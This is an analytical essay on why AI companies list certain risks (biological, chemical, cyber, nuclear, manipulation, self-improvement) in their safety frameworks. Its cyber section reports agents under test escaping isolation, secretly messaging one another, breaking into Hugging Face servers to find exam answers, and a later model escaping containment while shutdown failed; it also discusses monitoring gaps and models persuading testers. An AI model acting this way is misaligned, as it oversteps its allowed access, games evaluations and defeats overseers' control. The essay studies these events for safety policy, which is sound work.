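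Even so, the timing of biological testing fits the models' abilities much better than it fits the pandemic. American homeowners bought the most flood insurance a year after a flood, then bought steadily less. If memories of COVID-19 were driving biological testing, the testing should have been declining by 2025. Instead, the companies strengthened their safeguards that year and kept expanding their tests in 2026.

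### Whether companies would list biology without COVID-19

The best reason to think that AI companies would have listed biological weapons even without the pandemic is that every other influence on the companies would have remained. The UN had classed biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction since 1948, and a US law signed in 1990 had made possessing them a federal crime. Specialists ranked engineered disease among the worst dangers, a major funder of AI safety research supported work on it, and language models were learning biology from scientific papers. The companies also listed chemical weapons, which the pandemic doesn't explain.

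The opposing argument is that people judge a risk to be more important once they have lived through something like it. Before 2020, a company's directors had to imagine something outside their experience when someone warned them about engineered pandemics. Afterwards they had lived through lockdowns, as had the senators who heard Amodei testify in 2023 and the officials who wrote the first lists of AI risks. Without COVID-19, biology might have been one item among several, with a modest budget, as nuclear and radiological weapons are now for most companies.

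It helps to separate what the pandemic could teach from what it couldn't. The expected number of deaths each year from deliberate biological attacks is roughly

expected deaths = n × s × d

where n is the number of serious attempts in a year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average number of deaths when one does. COVID-19 is evidence about d, and some of that evidence is reassuring, since scientists produced vaccines within a year. About n and s it is nearly silent, because a natural outbreak has no attacker. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, which remains in dispute, the pandemic would also tell us something about accidents, but still very little about attacks. Uplift from AI mainly raises s, and it might raise n if more people come to think that an attack is feasible.

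If an analyst assumed before 2020 that a successful biological attack would kill one million people and now assumes ten million (both numbers are invented), their estimate of the danger will be ten times higher, even though they have learned nothing about attackers. That could be a fair correction for someone who had never thought about pandemics. It is harder to justify for biosecurity specialists, who already knew about the 1918 influenza, which by common estimates killed about 50 million people. If their concern jumped after 2020, the availability heuristic is a likely reason.

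COVID-19 may have raised n by showing people who wanted to cause mass disruption that a pathogen could do it, but there is hardly any evidence with which to check this. No known attacker has ever caused a pandemic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven areas of harm, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological case studies in it. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in the New York Times, reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate or hostile, because work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen. Attempts are therefore hard to count, even for a company that can examine its users' conversations.

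Biological weapons would very probably be on AI companies' lists of risks to evaluate even without COVID-19. It is harder to estimate how much the pandemic affected the amount of testing they get, because no company has published a testing budget by risk category and the models improved over the same years.

COVID-19 may also have affected which biological weapons companies test for. Much of the testing concerns viruses, especially contagious ones. The Active Site trial modelled the production of a virus, Anthropic uses several virology tests, and Reflection chose the pathogen behind the most famous pandemic of the twentieth century. Reflection says it chose this pathogen and a novice attacker to provide "the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". If a company selects a scenario partly because it will convince people, salience has influenced the test's design, even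 if the company had sound reasons for testing biology at all. However, threat modelling would also favour contagious viruses, because they can do more damage than pathogens that don't spread from person to person. The evidence fits both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Chemical, agricultural and other neglected threats

Anthropic and OpenAI both list chemical weapons alongside biological ones, but they test for chemical risks much less. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for both. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, all five of Anthropic's automated tests in this area are biological, and Anthropic relies on human reviewers for chemistry. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's decision on that model, points out that only three experts gave feedback on the model's ability to help with chemical weapons.

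The three chemistry reviewers disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 4, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2, so two of the three chemistry reviewers found the model more useful than the typical biology reviewer did. This could mean that chemistry is the more urgent problem, or it could mean nothing. Three reviewers are too few to tell, and adding more would be an inexpensive way to find out.

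AI has also produced a striking result in chemistry. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, recalls that a drug-discovery system, run in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The article also notes that many scientists consider present safeguards adequate. The system was a specialised tool and nobody made the molecules, so the episode is better evidence about design than about the rest of the work a weapon requires. But if companies simply followed striking events in AI, they would probably do more chemical testing than they do.

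Anthropic's use of COVID-19 as a yardstick probably makes the imbalance worse. Its threshold for novel weapons covers both chemical and biological weapons, but few chemical weapons could meet it, because they can't spread from person to person and would have great difficulty causing as much harm as COVID-19 did.

Agriculture gets even less attention. Both the United States and the Soviet Union once developed diseases to destroy crops. Natural outbreaks show that attacks on agriculture could be expensive. When foot-and-mouth disease reached British farms in 2001, the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals, and the outbreak cost about £8 billion. An attack that did the same damage would fall well below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's "mass casualty event" would exclude it because the victims were animals. California's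 law, with its threshold of $1 billion in property damage, might well include it. A crop disease that caused a famine could meet any of these definitions, but people would die more slowly, and the number of deaths would depend on food reserves and trade.

Anthropic did use a crop disease in testing Mythos 5.1. It paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop pathogen. The two teams with plant specialists scored slightly higher than the other three, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could make up for missing expertise, so crops were a convenient and fairly safe subject. The exercise did not measure whether a model could help someone attack a food supply.

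The companies have reasons for these gaps other than the pandemic. A contagious human disease has the highest potential death toll of the threats in this group, and virology has ready-made tests, so companies might have divided their effort the same way without COVID-19. The pandemic better explains why this division goes unquestioned, since few people who remember 2020 will ask whether a company is putting too much effort into pandemic risks.

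Evaluations may have a more serious gap in the types of attacker they cover than in the types of weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies fully agree only on the importance of measuring how much models help people with little skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a separate danger because they can bypass the checks that stop outsiders, and model safeguards do less to prevent this. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist in an American government laboratory, who would not have needed a chatbot to explain the basics.

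## Cyberattacks and the incidents of 2026

In the cyber incidents of 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real companies. AI companies could learn a great deal about language models from these incidents, whereas they could learn almost nothing about them from COVID-19. But the incidents were alarming and widely reported, so they could have distorted the companies' judgement as easily as they corrected it. Judging whether the companies learned or overreacted requires knowing what they already knew and which of their later decisions the incidents caused.

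### Cyber as a category before any AI incident

Cyberattacks had done enormous damage before any AI company wrote a safety framework. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden code in software updates from the company SolarWinds, which gave them access to several American government agencies. The following year a criminal group attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days.

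None of these attacks involved a language model. But unlike a natural outbreak, they were deliberate, so an analyst could learn from them how often people attempt such attacks, how often they succeed, and how much harm results. They gave companies a better reason to take cyberattacks more seriously than COVID-19 gave them to take biological attacks more seriously.

OpenAI tracked cybersecurity from the first version of its framework, in December 2023, when no AI model had caused a major security incident. Older attacks such as Colonial Pipeline and NotPetya may have helped to put cyber on the list, but OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't resemble them. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The Colonial Pipeline attackers got in with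 a leaked password, and NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, at hundreds of billions of dollars, would also exclude NotPetya. If OpenAI had based its threshold on recent attacks, it would probably have described something more like them.

Test results then gave OpenAI more reason to worry. In December 2025 it warned that its new models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, partly because models were increasingly able to work alone for long periods (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cyber. That month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every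 4.7 months since late 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). AISI measured length by the time a human expert would need. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

AISI also tests whether models can complete an entire attack on a simulated company network. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By the summer, the companies had a lot of evidence about what models could do in tests.

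### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cyber tests on several models. It had cut them off from the internet and reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around their isolation, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, played a smaller part.

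The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for answers to ExploitGym, a very hard test of hacking skill. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents, separate runs of a model that were each supposed to work alone, found a way to leave one another messages and began to share discoveries. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the unsolved 198. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

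According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models. The company's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

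The harm was small by the standards of a safety framework. The breach injured nobody, and the losses were far below hundreds of billions of dollars. It is best understood as a near miss, because the models were pursuing exam answers and the harm could have been far worse if they had been pursuing something more dangerous.

OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities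 of our AI models". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among other teams, but adds that this sequence does not prove a connection.

OpenAI underestimated abilities it had been measuring for years because the tests measured whether a model could break into a system when asked. They gave OpenAI much less information about whether a model would attack a real company without being asked, and whether skills that worked in a simulation would also work outside one. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities AISI had measured did apply in real settings. The company was right to change its mind in response to this new information.

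### Astra's Critical rating

On August 7, seventeen days after admitting that its models were responsible for the breach, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on the model's test results and expert assessments. Astra was not involved in the breach.

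By September 1, OpenAI was sure. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new ways into both.

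Tests by outsiders are a good check on whether the breach frightened OpenAI's staff into giving a rating that they would not have given in June. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

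Irregular also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting to what they found and recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On 22 narrower tasks, such as simulated network attacks and exploiting software flaws, Astra solved 20 at least once. These results show that Astra's abilities had grown sharply, so fear left over from July is a poor explanation of the higher rating. They don't settle whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

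### Which changes the breach caused

On August 18 OpenAI announced many new safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, because a company looks wiser for planning its precautions than for adopting them after an embarrassment. Readers can roughly check the claim against OpenAI's own documents.

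| Change at OpenAI | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Immediate halt to research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach |
| Training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | Mainly the breach |
| New test of whether a model attacks the systems around it when it can't solve a task | The breach |
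| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | Test results |
| Suspension of work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Test results |
| Restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Test results |
| Two-week pause in some training | Both, though OpenAI later linked it to the breach |
| Monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both |
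| Planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Both, though OpenAI emphasises the progress of its models |

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The company also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Forlini describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

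Some of this would have happened without the breach, because a Critical rating already required safeguards during development. But OpenAI's rule for High models applied only before release, so it offered little protection against a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI closed that gap by extending the monitoring to tests of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the breach is the most likely reason it noticed the gap.

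So far the breach has affected safeguards more than the categories themselves. OpenAI's three tracked categories had not changed by November. After OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reported, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing, but Anthropic still has no threshold specific to cyberattacks. Its case is the better test, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that companies choose categories mainly by what has recently alarmed them, though a few months may be too short a time to judge. OpenAI's rewritten framework will provide more evidence, particularly if it adds a category for loss of control, which had no real precedent when companies first listed it.

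### How far one incident should change an estimate

Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier knowledge with new observations, can show when a big change of mind is reasonable. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many serious incidents of some kind happen each year, and assumes that they occur independently and at a steady rate. The analyst can represent what they already know by a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). This works as if they had already watched for b years and counted a incidents, so their estimate of the yearly rate is a divided by b. If they then see k incidents in t more years, the estimate becomes

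(a + k) / (b + t)

The table compares two analysts who start with the same estimate, one incident every ten years, but have very different amounts of evidence for it. The numbers are invented.

| Earlier knowledge | Estimate at the start | After a year with one incident | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 10) | 0.10 | 2/11, about 0.18 | 1/11, about 0.09 |
| Gamma(10, 100) | 0.10 | 11/101, about 0.11 | 10/101, about 0.10 |

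The same incident raises the first analyst's estimate by 82% and the second's by 9%, though neither is biased. An event should change people's opinions most when they had little evidence beforehand, so a company that revises its view sharply after a single breach may be reasoning well.

Under the formula, an analyst who raised their estimate from 0.10 to 0.50 after one incident would be treating all their earlier knowledge as worth only fifteen months of observation. They might be able to defend that for a very new technology, but it would be an overreaction if they had claimed a month earlier to have decades of relevant evidence.

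Relaxing too early is also a mistake. One quiet year after the incident should lower the first analyst's estimate only from 0.18 to 0.17, and either analyst's estimate takes nine quiet years to fall back to 0.10. If OpenAI cut its new monitoring in 2027 merely because nothing had gone wrong for a year, it would be discounting the incident faster than the evidence justified.

Nobody in July 2026 had evidence like the second analyst's about break-ins by AI models acting on their own. Years without an incident are weak evidence if the models of those years could not have caused one. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so even a quiet 2025 revealed little about 2026. Records of ordinary cybercrime go back decades. The breach should therefore have greatly changed estimates of how often models attack without instructions, but hardly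 changed estimates of how often criminals use ransomware.

The assumption of a steady rate is the weakest part of the example. In its commentary *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, the AI research organisation Epoch AI expects many more attacks at least as sophisticated if abilities of this level become widely available or if models continue to act on their own. The formula would then give too low an estimate, because it would average the higher current rate of attacks with the lower past rate.

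Counting the incidents is difficult too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after OpenAI did. If an analyst with a Gamma(1, 10) prior counted one incident for each company, their estimate would rise to 4/11, or about 0.36. But Anthropic, at least, found its cases after OpenAI's disclosure, and similar ones may have gone unnoticed in earlier years, so the analyst would do better to reconsider those years as well. A run of disclosures can look like a sudden wave of attacks, and that impression can start an availability cascade.

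### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had seen much of this before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios reported that on June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. They decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. In a separate case, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company described that escape only a day before it admitted to the breach.

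There was already enough evidence in May to justify concern. OpenAI could have learned from the earlier signs that its agents were evading their restrictions and working together, though the breach added proof that the models could get into a well-known company's systems. OpenAI made major changes only after another company had been harmed, which is good evidence that salience influenced its response.

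OpenAI gives a less psychological explanation, which is that the people who led the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. It is believable that the information had not reached them in a large company, but that doesn't explain the decision on June 27, when the staff on call did know about the board. Both explanations imply neglect before July. There is much less sign of overreaction afterwards, since Irregular's results suggest that the stricter controls on Astra were justified.

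### Whether companies prepare for the last incident

A company can respond proportionately to an incident and still learn too narrow a lesson from it. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the ban on box-cutters after September 11, and OpenAI's response is open to some of the same criticism. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and built a test in which models could attack the systems around them instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

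That large apparent improvement did not carry over to a different evaluation, which AISI published on September 28. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two evaluations set up different situations, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that Astra had become safer in the circumstances of July without becoming safer in general.

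The isolation of OpenAI's research systems had a similar weakness. The company spent weeks strengthening that isolation after the breach. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 another internal research model found a gap and escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the mechanism for shutting it down failed. OpenAI paused training again, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

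The usual reply is that near misses are the best data available. No company can responsibly cause a catastrophe to study it, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades for the same reason. The July breach gave OpenAI a detailed record of how its agents behaved over several weeks, and the company ran its monitoring systems on that record to see what they would have caught. It also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating during training, which would have been hard to discover through threat modelling alone and could have made the behaviour more likely.

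OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and says it wants methods that work against unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. Some of its measures are general in this way. The monitoring applies to all training and testing with tools, whatever the task, and in September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run of this type. The measures closest to the details of what happened in July fared worst in September.

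On balance, near misses are good evidence about safeguards, and a company that ignored the Hugging Face breach because the next one might be different would lose the most informative evidence it had. They are much weaker evidence about which risks to evaluate, because they don't come from all dangers equally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was giving them very hard hacking problems with their safeguards reduced, and AISI has reported unauthorised behaviour by an agent during one of its own cyber tests. Companies that run thousands of cyber tests will record cyber incidents, but few near misses will be recorded for a danger that nobody tests for. A company that relied on near misses to choose its risk categories would therefore keep finding reasons to study the risks it was already studying.

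## Nuclear weapons, manipulation and self-improvement as test cases

Nuclear weapons, manipulation and AI self-improvement are more useful for separating the competing explanations than biology and cyber, which companies have a reason to list under every explanation. If companies chose categories in response to vivid events, nuclear weapons should be near the top of every list and self-improvement should be missing. If governments determined the categories, nuclear weapons should stay on companies' lists for as long as they are on official ones. If companies chose risks according to what they could measure, they should have been reluctant to include either manipulation or self-improvement.

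### Nuclear weapons

While AI companies were writing their frameworks, nuclear war was in the news more than at almost any other time since the Cold War. Yet two of the leading companies removed nuclear weapons from their main thresholds during this period. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and President Putin put its nuclear forces on alert within days. In November 2024, Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

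OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons as part of CBRN in its first framework, in December 2023, then moved them to the research categories in the April 2025 version. OpenAI acknowledges that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but argues that building a working weapon takes a great deal more expertise, much of it classified. A builder would also need specialised equipment and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Because the law restricts both the information and the equipment, a company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

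The point about materials comes from threat modelling. A chatbot can explain how a bomb works but can't supply plutonium, so its help would leave the hardest step undone. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI was already especially worried about novices making chemical and biological weapons because the materials for those are easier to get. It therefore didn't invent this reason in 2025 to justify a decision it had already made. The point about classified information has to do with measuring the danger, and it would apply even if the danger were large.

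Most of OpenAI's argument doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which OpenAI demoted at the same time, because a dirty bomb needs no fissile material or classified design. The company does say that nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, and that it will give nuclear risks priority in its research. The argument is also weaker for governments than for terrorists. A country with enrichment plants has already overcome the physical barrier, and expert help with design or engineering might save it years.

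Anthropic seems to have had governments in mind when, on March 31, 2025, it added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Two weeks later, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction and demoted nuclear weapons, although both companies had seen the same news.

Anthropic then left nuclear weapons out of version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, which has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. In the changelog, Anthropic describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for the omission. One possible reason is that the company's published criteria give lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare, unless AI is likely to change the pattern, and no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon. But chemical and biological attacks have been rare too, so Anthropic must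 also have judged that AI would change more in those fields. A legislative proposal from Anthropic gives priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, and mentions neither nuclear nor chemical weapons.

Anthropic has worked on the nuclear danger, even though it removed the threshold. In April 2024 it began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of its Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. They used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones.

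Neither side could show the other its real data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Real traffic is harder because dangerous conversations are so rare. If 100 conversations in 10 million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand (both rates are hypothetical), it would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A test with a few hundred prompts could easily miss such a low false-alarm rate.

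Anthropic found false alarms once it used the classifier on real conversations. During what it calls "recent events in the Middle East", probably the strikes on Iran, people asked Claude about nuclear weapons because they had been following the news, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. This is the clearest sign of recent nuclear crises in the two companies' safety work. The crises changed what users asked about but had no visible effect on the thresholds, which don't refer to any war or nuclear threat.

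The partnership also weakens OpenAI's point about measurement. A company can't study nuclear weapons alone, but it can do a good deal with a government's help, and OpenAI has said that it will consult American national security officials too. OpenAI's document for regulators, published on May 28, 2026, covers nuclear weapons because the law requires it. But OpenAI repeats its reasons for not studying them fully, and the two higher levels of CBRN risk describe only biological and chemical threats, so the document has no nuclear threshold.

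News about nuclear war may well not make people think of chatbots, because they picture it as something governments do with missiles. Someone who thinks vivid events determined the categories could offer this as a reply, but it means that the companies' staff asked what a model would add to the danger before listing it, which is threat modelling. The demotion also counts against dread as an explanation.

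### Manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework treated persuasion as a danger on par with cyberattacks. OpenAI set the risk levels for persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders, on the theory that a model makes persuasive content almost free to produce, up to the model's own level of skill.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why OpenAI thought it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common |
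| Medium | Like an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a talk with a random person | Would help scammers, biased journalists and political campaigns |
| High | Like someone able to change a whole country | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their own interests | Could be used to control nations and extract secrets |

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category entirely rather than keep it as a research category. OpenAI says that the risks don't meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws and technical standards for labelling where content came from. It still prohibits using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns that use them.

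The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document. A model that could control nations could surely cause the thousands of deaths that the definition requires. Either OpenAI exaggerated in 2023 or it dismissed the highest level of its own scale too quickly in 2025. It could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with sandbagging, which causes no direct harm. A research category only requires the potential to contribute to severe harm.

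thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted the demotion of nuclear weapons but objected strongly to this removal. The only technical ground for it that he could find was the rule that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He thinks the rule has a sensible purpose, since a company can afford to wait if it can repair the damage later. His objection is that persuasion might prevent the repair. People whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to undo the harm, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its own testers that it wasn't very persuasive.

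This argument is good for OpenAI's Critical level but weaker for the lower levels, because a model that helps a campaign write better leaflets doesn't stop journalists from exposing the campaign. But one category can cover all of these levels, and OpenAI has kept cyber as a tracked category even though most cyberattacks are also repairable.

Other critics suspected worse motives. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, who wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, thought the company had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies drop a risk just as their models get close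 to it. Her worry had some basis, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion less than two months earlier, though Medium was still two levels below Critical.

An unnamed AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, saying that manipulation is vaguer and more morally ambiguous than a weapons attack, and hard to test before release. Their article also mentions a study in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, which most people would call a benefit. OpenAI did have tests, however, including one that compared a model's arguments with replies people had posted on a debating forum. Such a test can show that a model argues well, but whether thousands of fake accounts using the model would change an election also depends on who sees the messages and whom they trust.

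In its document for regulators, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, sets no risk levels for it, and says that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which leave traces in a company's records, but monitoring wouldn't work for a model that people can download and run themselves.

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company presented the addition as a product of its own research into how AI systems manipulate people. Both companies have plenty of expertise, and they made their decisions within five months of each other. Threat modelling could justify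 either decision, so neither is much evidence that the company relied on it.

The timing of OpenAI's decisions on persuasion fits the electoral calendar fairly well, although events between them should have kept interest high. OpenAI listed persuasion as a risk category in December 2023, just before a year in which more than sixty countries held national elections, and dropped it five months after the American presidential election. Most of its staff would also have remembered the Russian influence campaign of 2016. This looks like the way people buy flood insurance after a flood and later drop it. The events that should have kept interest high include a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote. That December, four months before OpenAI dropped the category, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential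 election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

The timing of Google DeepMind's decision to add a manipulation threshold fits EU regulation better than the electoral calendar, which it doesn't fit at all. In April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code, published in July, required companies that signed it to assess harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added its threshold two months later. OpenAI also signed the code but dealt with manipulation in a separate document. The code can therefore explain why both companies cover manipulation, but not why only Google DeepMind put it in its main framework.

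### Self-improvement and loss of control

No disaster put self-improvement on the companies' lists, and the idea is much older than the companies. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described how this might happen. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase OpenAI used in 2023 to explain why a model that could do AI research entirely on its own belonged at the Critical level.

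OpenAI's account of how it drew up that first list fits this history. The company was looking for the smallest set of "tripwires", warning signs that would have to appear before any catastrophe it could "reasonably envision". It included model autonomy because a model would need it to copy itself out of the company's systems, gather resources or improve itself. Someone listing past disasters would not come up with a category like this, because autonomy is a step toward several disasters rather than a disaster itself. The words "reasonably envision" still leave some room for the availability heuristic, because people can envision some catastrophes more easily than others.

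The companies then revised the category for reasons unrelated to the news. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, which the company later said it had chosen partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 it decided that the level of ability it had described did not justify stronger safeguards, so it made the threshold a trigger for more tests instead. In the same revision it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, because progress might then outpace the company's ability to evaluate it.

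OpenAI made nearly the same change six months later. When it split up "model autonomy", it moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to the research categories because their threat models were not mature enough. It singled out self-improvement as a plausible, new and potentially irreversible risk. One company may have influenced the other, but either way the argument was about how harm might occur. thezvi disagreed with the result. Citing a new benchmark rather than an accident, he argued that models were already getting close to replicating themselves, and that a company that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail will miss others.

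Self-improvement is also very hard to measure, which counts against the idea that companies keep only what they can test. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for the second time in four months and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling has a precise meaning here. If AI systems normally improve by a factor g in a year, doubled progress means

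g × g = g²

in a year, because two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, g is 9, so the doubled rate is 81.

The formula is clear, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. Anthropic had to decide whether steady progress would count if automation was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and concluded that it would not. Even before these revisions, Anthropic had found its judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 more subjective than it wanted. A company that cared mainly about convenient tests would have dropped the category by now, though convenience did affect which fields Anthropic tests within it.

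Loss of control has a similar history but more official support. Later frameworks may include it because the government lists of 2023 did, though Turing and Good had described the danger long before. OpenAI still calls its levels for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The agent incidents of 2026 made the danger easier to picture, but they happened too late to explain why it is on the lists.

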